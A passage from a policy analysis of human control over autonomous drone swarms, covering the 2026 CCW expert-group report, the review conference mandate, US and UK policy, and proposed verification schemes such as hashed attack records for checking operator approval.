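A limit is also of little use if the software can change it. A further measure would have prevented a weapon from substantially modifying its own mission parameters without human authorisation. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, because a lawful update might take place within limits already set. Belgium worried that an employee of the manufacturer might count as the authorising human, and wanted the approval to come from someone operating the system.

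This was one reason for a long argument over word order. The older drafts referred to "human judgement and control", and the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. Israel supported the change because the older phrase could suggest continuous human control over the weapon. Pakistan replied that only people decide how large an area is or how long a mission lasts, and that "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, likewise asked the group to put "human" before both "control" and "judgment".

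### What survived in the adopted report

The chair circulated a revised draft on Thursday 3 September. According to the transcript of that day's session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he described part of the paragraph on measures as essentially in line with the 2023 report, with some clarification. Switzerland and Austria called the draft a minimum basis for moving forward, and the United States said its main remaining concern was legal accuracy.

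The group adopted its final report by consensus. The official date is Friday 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock, but the meeting ran into the early hours of Saturday. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

Paragraph 25 characterises the weapons and paragraph 36 deals with measures of control. The limits on types of targets, duration and area probably survived in some form, because they were in the wording that delegations debated that week and Human Rights Watch does not list them among the elements cut from the final version. The exact wording of the adopted paragraph 36 is unconfirmed, as is whether the limit on the number of engagements was restored. Nothing suggests that the group added a figure for any of the limits.

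According to Human Rights Watch, the report lost all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development. The organization attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Losing the references to predictability matters especially for limits set before launch, because these are useful only if the commander can foresee how the swarm will behave within them. The chair's summary mentions a related requirement, that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This is a weaker safeguard, because an unreliable weapon could meet it as long as people understood that it was unreliable.

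### A formation chosen by people

Before the adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the characterisation depends on a system's capabilities, not on its main function or its designers' intent. He explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping determined by the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon that works from a category of targets, by contrast, remains an autonomous weapon, because the system itself determines which objects in the category to attack.

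The contrast implies that the characterisation excludes a weapon that can only attack a group chosen by people. Suppose an officer examines each of twelve radar vehicles in a reconnaissance photograph and sends twelve drones to destroy them, and the drones decide among themselves which vehicle each will attack. On the chair's reading, people have chosen the targets, and the drones' division of the work does not seem to change that. This reading is sensible, because a person has judged each vehicle and it makes no moral difference which drone hits it.

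If the officer instead orders the drones to destroy any radar vehicles in the field, the drones are selecting targets by category, even if they hit the same twelve. A tester could show the difference quite cheaply by driving a thirteenth radar vehicle into the field. Drones restricted to the officer's twelve would leave it alone, while drones matching a profile would attack it.

To pass the test, the drones must keep track of the specific vehicles. If they lose sight of them for twenty minutes and then search nearby for something similar, they are again selecting targets by category. The scattered tanks in Just Security's example would raise this problem, and the American directive doesn't resolve it. For the CCW text, the chair's reading gives a fairly clear answer, at least if the drones can no longer tell the original tanks from others.

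Two difficulties remain. First, the characterisation depends on capability, so a swarm that can search for targets by category would apparently still be an autonomous weapon when its commander gives it twelve particular vehicles to attack. Second, the chair's explanation does not limit the size of a group or require anyone to examine each member. An officer who circles 300 vehicles on a satellite image might claim to have determined a group, even if he has not looked closely at any of them.

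### Minimum requirements or a list of options

Governments also disagreed about whether every autonomous weapon must be subject to the measures of control. The ICRC regards the measures as a minimum, and its delegate warned that they would become meaningless if states could treat them as optional. Bangladesh and Belgium also wanted clear obligations. Israel, Canada and Australia saw the measures as a list of tools from which armed forces choose according to the circumstances. Pakistan would have preferred mandatory wording but was willing to accept a text that left the question open.

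The United States took a position between these. In March it had refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In the September debate it called three measures always necessary:

- a responsible chain of command;
- an assessment of the expected effects, including harm to civilians;
- measures that limit that harm.

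Restrictions on scale, duration and area were examples of the last of these. The American delegate thought the word "can" was too weak, because the law requires more than the ability to limit a weapon's effects. But the United States wanted measures for redirecting, suspending or cancelling an attack only "to the extent feasible". Under its wording, a commander would always have to take some step to limit civilian harm, but would not necessarily have to set a time limit or keep the ability to stop the swarm.

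Russia considers human control important for complying with IHL but thinks states should choose its specific forms and methods, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the adoption. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Under Russia's position, a state could adopt every limit in the draft, but no one else could require it to do so, which would make human control impossible to check from outside.

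Turkey joined the consensus on condition that the text created no new legal obligations and that "control and human judgment" set no standard beyond existing IHL. It also put on record that, in its view, paragraph 36(d) does not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, for instance to navigate or protect itself. That is reasonable for navigation, but if the authorised parameters are very broad, a weapon could make large changes to its own mission without anyone approving each one.

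Austria told the preparatory meeting that the report fell well below its expectations, partly because a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still considered the text a solid basis for a treaty. It argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements and asked the review conference to authorise negotiations instead. Support for negotiations had been growing. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members in favour in August, and Human Rights Watch reported 70 in September, a majority of the convention's parties.

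### The two-year mandate

The review conference ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026 without authorising treaty negotiations. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Austria and six other countries had formally proposed negotiations, but under the consensus rule a single objection could block the proposal.

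The conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews reports that a binding protocol remains possible. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president explains that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The experts could in principle write a treaty under either word, but governments that oppose binding rules have not committed to one.

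The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged its limitations. The ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The ICRC also pointed to a resolution, approved by a UN General Assembly committee in October, in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument. Such a resolution can pass even if the states most likely to use these weapons object, but it can't bind them.

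The mandate goes further than the previous one, which required the experts only to formulate elements of a possible instrument. They could now cap the number of attacks allowed before reauthorisation, or require each state to set and record its own figures for every mission, but the mandate's reported terms require neither.

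## Who can check compliance, and how

A limit on a swarm may be easy for the army operating it to check but nearly impossible for a rival government to check from abroad. If a treaty capped a swarm at six attacks, the army could easily count them because it has the drones, the software and the logs, but it would also have reasons to want the count to show compliance. A rival government would have every reason to check carefully, but it couldn't see inside the control room.

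### Reviewing and testing a swarm at home

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. The protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely learn what the reviews covered.

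Lawyers can review a rifle by looking at the rifle and its ammunition, but with a swarm, a lot depends on how the drones combine their separate readings into a decision to attack. In an article on the Lieber Institute's website, Oktenli argues that how they do this is a legal choice as well as an engineering one, and should be part of the weapons review. Engineers make that choice long before the swarm flies, and if their design has no step at which a person decides, a commander can't point to one afterwards.

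Lawyers can find a missing approval step in a design, but they can't tell from it whether an operator will notice a mislabelled van. To find that out, testers need ordinary crews with ordinary training. The commanders at Fort Campbell would be poor test subjects because they had spent four years on their system.

Testers should also certify the crew and the system together. Suppose the software passes its test with two wrong targets in every hundred proposals, because its makers assume that operators will catch 90 per cent of them. The operators pass their own test by catching 90 per cent of errors at one proposal a minute, but in the field they get three a minute and catch only 40 per cent. The swarm then makes 1.2 wrong strikes per hundred proposals instead of 0.2. A joint certificate would state the software version, the display, the number of drones, the rate of proposals and the type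 of terrain, and it would lapse when any of these changed significantly.

Bode and Watts want international law to require operators to understand how a system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses. An examiner could test this by asking an operator to predict what the drones will do when a van with a hot engine parks beside a radar. Bode and Watts add that stringent training is necessary but "not a panacea", because some tasks are too fast or too complex for anyone.

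After a mission, investigators depend on logs. Oktenli says a good swarm log would record when the sensors agreed or disagreed, the probability the system assigned to each identification, what led to it, and whether it switched back and forth before settling. These entries all describe the machine, so to check human control, the log also has to record what the operator's screen showed, when it appeared, and how she responded.

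### The American directive

Most of these checks appear in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires senior officials to review a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it, and three officials must approve it each time. At the second review, they must verify that tests have shown that the displays, training and tactics allow appropriate human judgement, that lawyers have completed their review, and that someone will monitor changes in how and where the forces use the weapon. The armed services must also certify that operators have had the necessary training.

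Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks, if they fire only at equipment. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, so a swarm that attacks only a "specific target group" chosen by an operator would not need the review. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration.

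That notice to Congress matters because everyone else in the process works for the government. The directive allows only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces to join the working group that advises on reviews. These members have the access they need, but their superiors may want the weapon.

The directive sets no ratio, minimum review time or maximum number of attacks. It requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but does not specify those levels. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

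A newer version of the directive may exist, but this is unconfirmed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it yearly after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 revision as the latest, and in July, Just Security described the update as pending.

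The memorandum gives some idea of what the update must be consistent with. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A swarm would arguably meet that definition if its operator could see that a drone had hit a van and then ground the swarm. The memorandum also orders standard testing methods within 120 days, but these may stay secret.

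Other American rules do set numerical limits, but on how long reviewers may take. In a September 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed. It is striking that the rules give lawyers a deadline but set no minimum time for operators, although speed is easier to defend for weapons that shoot down drones than for a swarm that hunts vehicles among civilians.

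Some evidence also suggests that officials do not always follow their own policies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts, which suggests that the problem is wider.

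Testing could also become less independent. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate bill that would create a command for robotic weapons with its own authority to run operational tests. Such a command would know the weapons well, but it would be judging equipment it wanted to use. Congress had not adopted the provision when the article appeared.

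Outsiders have trouble even obtaining the rules. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The public can't check this statement against the revised doctrine because the only edition available dates from 2018.

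### British policy and company contracts

Britain's main rulebook for military AI, including weapons, is JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It makes senior officers responsible for AI in their part of the ministry and requires project teams to assess ethical risks and collect evidence that a system is safe throughout its life. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That wording is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels", and JSP 936 does not appear to attach a ratio, review time or other figure to it.

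An AI supplier could in principle set a stricter condition by contract. OpenAI published part of its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, which bars the use of OpenAI's systems to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause therefore relies on the Pentagon's own standard. It is unconfirmed whether any unpublished contract between an AI company and a defence ministry sets a measurable condition.

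A company would struggle to enforce even a precise clause. The White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant temporary waivers. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements, according to its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

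A company could still promise, for example, that its software will accept an approval only after showing the picture for 30 seconds, and ask for an outside audit of the logs. Without an audit, it would probably not learn of a breach, because it can't see how soldiers use software that runs on a drone or a classified network.

### Certifying the weapon instead of relying on the operator

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the engineer Mary Cummings, who co-wrote the study of people supervising four drones, argues that the debate should focus on "meaningful human certification" rather than meaningful human control. She reasons that a person's presence during an attack guarantees little, because people who attack targets under time pressure and with poor information often make mistakes. In her view, an autonomous weapon should have to perform better in rigorous tests than people would.

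The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns support Cummings's view of human control, and a test before deployment is much easier to supervise than a decision in combat. Her proposal is also stricter than it may sound, because she has long criticised machine vision as unreliable.

To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one object in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. If engineers then change the recognition software substantially, the testers have to start again. The standard "better than people" is also hard to test because it is ambiguous. A rested specialist with a good picture sets a much higher standard than a tired conscript with a bad one.

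Certification also does not provide anyone who can respond to what testers did not foresee. A swarm that recognises radars better than any soldier may still attack one while refugees are walking past it. Cummings is right that human control without testing is a weak safeguard, but for a swarm that searches for targets, it is better to certify the weapon together with the people who can stop it.

A rival government also has little reason to trust a certificate, because it did not watch the tests and can't tell whether the army later changed the software.

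### What a foreign inspector can see

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for ICRAC, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets, which have no compliance measures. A government might find it harder to trust a rival on swarms, because an army that secretly removed its human approval step could react faster than an enemy that kept one.

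Suppose an army shows foreign inspectors fifty drones and five control stations. Each station directs ten drones, and no drone attacks without approval. That night a technician changes two settings. One station can now direct all fifty drones, and each attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it within ten seconds. Inspectors who return in the morning will find the same equipment.

Inspecting the software would not solve this. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject such an inspection as far too intrusive, and notes that they could upload a different version soon afterwards. The American directive requires tests to show that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is good engineering, but it makes the problem worse because an army could remove an approval step just as quickly.

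Inspectors could check some outer limits by examining the hardware. A drone with a forty-minute battery can't search for nine hours, and one with a single warhead can't attack twice. Altmann would prefer to ban armed uncrewed vehicles altogether, since inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts, but he accepts that this is no longer realistic because around 40 countries already have armed drones.

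### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking human control after an attack rather than before it. Their scheme depends on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. A state can therefore hand over the code immediately and keep the file secret until later.

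With Altmann's later additions, the scheme works like this:

1. States register their remotely operated weapons with an international organisation. Control stations, and preferably the weapons too, carry a recorder called a "glass box", whose design is open to everyone.
2. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the commands she gave, and a video of her hands and the screen. It also records codes that identify her and the responsible commander. The codes can be stored on physical keys without which the weapon won't work.
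3. The system calculates the hash of the record from just before target selection to the attack command. The glass box stores the hash with the exact time.
4. The weapon's own glass box records when it fired and a hash of the weapon's data. Immediately after the attack, the control station sends its hash and time to the weapon, which stores them as evidence that the two were in contact.
5. The organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure connection. The original records stay with the state.
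6. Months later, the organisation chooses some attacks at random, or because they look suspicious, and asks for the records. It recalculates the hashes and compares them with the ones it already has.

If the codes match, nobody has changed the record since the state sealed it. The command must also have come before the shot, and inspectors can check this only if the two clocks agree closely. If the clocks differ by two seconds, inspectors can't tell whether a command came one second before the shot or one second after it.

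Checking a random sample of attacks can be effective if the records are complete. If 5 per cent of attacks break the rules, a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation. If only 1 per cent do, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

The scheme suits weapons that need approval for each attack, which Gubrud and Altmann want the law to require. It works much less well when the operator has only a veto, because an operator who lets an attack proceed gives no command. The record can show that the system announced the attack and that nobody stopped it. But unless the video showed the operator's face, the record would look much the same whether she was paying attention and agreed with the attack or was looking elsewhere.

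### Forged input, lost drones and military secrets

A hash can prove that a record has not changed since the state sealed it, but the record may already have been false. For example, an army could let software choose every target and film a soldier pressing a key. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command. Their scheme makes forgery harder because the forger has to produce the operator's screen, the video and the commands before the glass box seals them, rather than after a scandal. But the box will still seal prepared footage if the army can feed it in.

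An enemy can also corrupt the data that reaches a swarm. Oktenli describes an adversary who gradually distorts the swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks. The logs would be wrong even though they were consistent and nobody had tampered with them. He therefore wants states to protect incoming data as a separate duty from keeping good logs. Investigators of a particular strike would need independent evidence, such as wreckage or a satellite photograph, to find out whether a target logged as a radar was actually a van.

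Lost drones are a bigger problem for swarms than for most weapons, because many small drones destroy themselves, and their glass boxes, when they attack. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station calculate both hashes. This preserves the data but removes an independent check, since both records come from equipment in the same room. He acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need work.

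Jamming also makes compliance harder to check. A drone that attacks after losing contact has broken the rule, but there may be no record of the attack, and the army can say that the enemy shot the drone down. If both sides fly similar drones, investigators may not even be able to establish whose drone carried out the attack. A treaty could require armies to account for every registered drone, but even an honest army that loses hundreds a week could be unable to account for hundreds of them.

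Secrecy is the most likely reason for governments to refuse checks. Altmann suggests waiting until a record no longer matters to the fighting, probably not much longer than a year. But some wars last longer, and the picture on an operator's screen also shows how good the drone's sensors are, which an army may want to hide for decades. One solution is to hash the times, pictures and identities separately. The state could then prove that an operator spent 40 seconds on a target without revealing what she saw. It would have to add a random number to each part before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could identify an operator in an army of a thousand operators by hashing all thousand identity codes and seeing which one matched.

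Anyone who stole the database of hashes would learn how many attacks an army had made and when, because the database also contains the time of each attack. Gubrud and Altmann say that a stolen database would contain only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. The state could hide the number of attacks by submitting one hash a day that covers all its records, but inspectors would then find it harder to notice a missing record.

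None of these problems clearly rules out the scheme, but it is still an untested concept. Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still had to study systematically how states might cheat, and he suggested starting with simulations.

Gubrud and Altmann's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* proposes supplementing records with routine inspections and relying on national intelligence to discover any forbidden programme large enough to be a strategic threat. Relying on intelligence was more persuasive when few armies were testing swarms. Now an army can openly test a swarm that needs approval for each attack, and foreign intelligence would have trouble telling whether someone switched off the approval requirement for some flights.

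Altmann also suggests watching for behaviour that people could not have produced, such as very fast reactions or more independent groups of drones than a plausible number of operators could direct. If a swarm finds and attacks forty scattered targets within a minute, and each review takes 20 seconds, reviewing them all in that minute would take at least 14 people. An army known to have only three control stations would need to explain how it did this. Its operators might have approved the targets earlier, which would be a good reason to ask for the records.

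### Recording the software and the limits

Proposals and rules from 2026 focus more on software. CSIS wants governments to treat the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. A reviewer would then examine the program that connects the drones to the operator, and a new version could trigger another review even if the drones were unchanged.

The American directive already requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Because "substantially" is open to argument, a clearer rule would require recertification after any change to the approval step, the veto window or the number of drones that one station can direct, however small the change to the code.

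To enforce such a rule, inspectors must know which software version a drone was running. Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 require development teams to record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These rules cover software development, not what a particular drone was running during an attack. The drone could record that by including a hash of its installed software and settings in each attack record. Inspectors could then compare it with the hash of the version that passed the tests, without reading any code. A protected chip would have to compute the hash, because altered software could report the approved version's hash instead of its own.

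The same method would work well for limits set before launch. The army could write the target types, area, duration and maximum number of attacks into a file and submit its hash before the drones take off. If a drone later hits a van three kilometres outside the permitted area, the army can't enlarge that area afterwards undetected. An investigator who obtained the file could also judge whether the limits were sensible, which the hash alone would not show.

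### How checkable each measure is

| Measure | Evidence needed | When someone can check it | Who can check it | Easiest way to comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | A record of who could stop each armed drone, and of how many drones each station could direct | During the mission or from logs afterwards | The state's own inspectors; foreign observers only when the numbers are implausible | Assign drones to people who aren't watching them |
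| Review time | The times at which evidence appeared and the operator decided | Afterwards, from logs | The state's own auditors; an international organisation if it has sealed records | Leave each picture open for the minimum time, then accept |
| Attention | Results of tests with planted errors, using ordinary crews and the current software | Before deployment and in regular retests | Testers outside the unit; foreign states only if the army invites them | Test the best crew on easy errors |
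| Limits set before launch | The mission file, and the time and place of each attack | The file before launch; the attacks afterwards | The state's own lawyers and auditors; foreign investigators in part, from wreckage and sealed files | Set limits so wide that they never matter |

The state under inspection holds most of the evidence in the table. The main exception is the location of an attack, which others can often establish from news reports, residents' accounts or satellite images without the army's help. Gubrud and Altmann cite the monitor of the landmine and cluster munition bans, a non-governmental project that has in practice become the respected independent check on compliance. A similar group could compare reported drone strikes with any limits a government had published. It could not check whether operators were paying attention, because the damage at a strike site doesn't show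 this.
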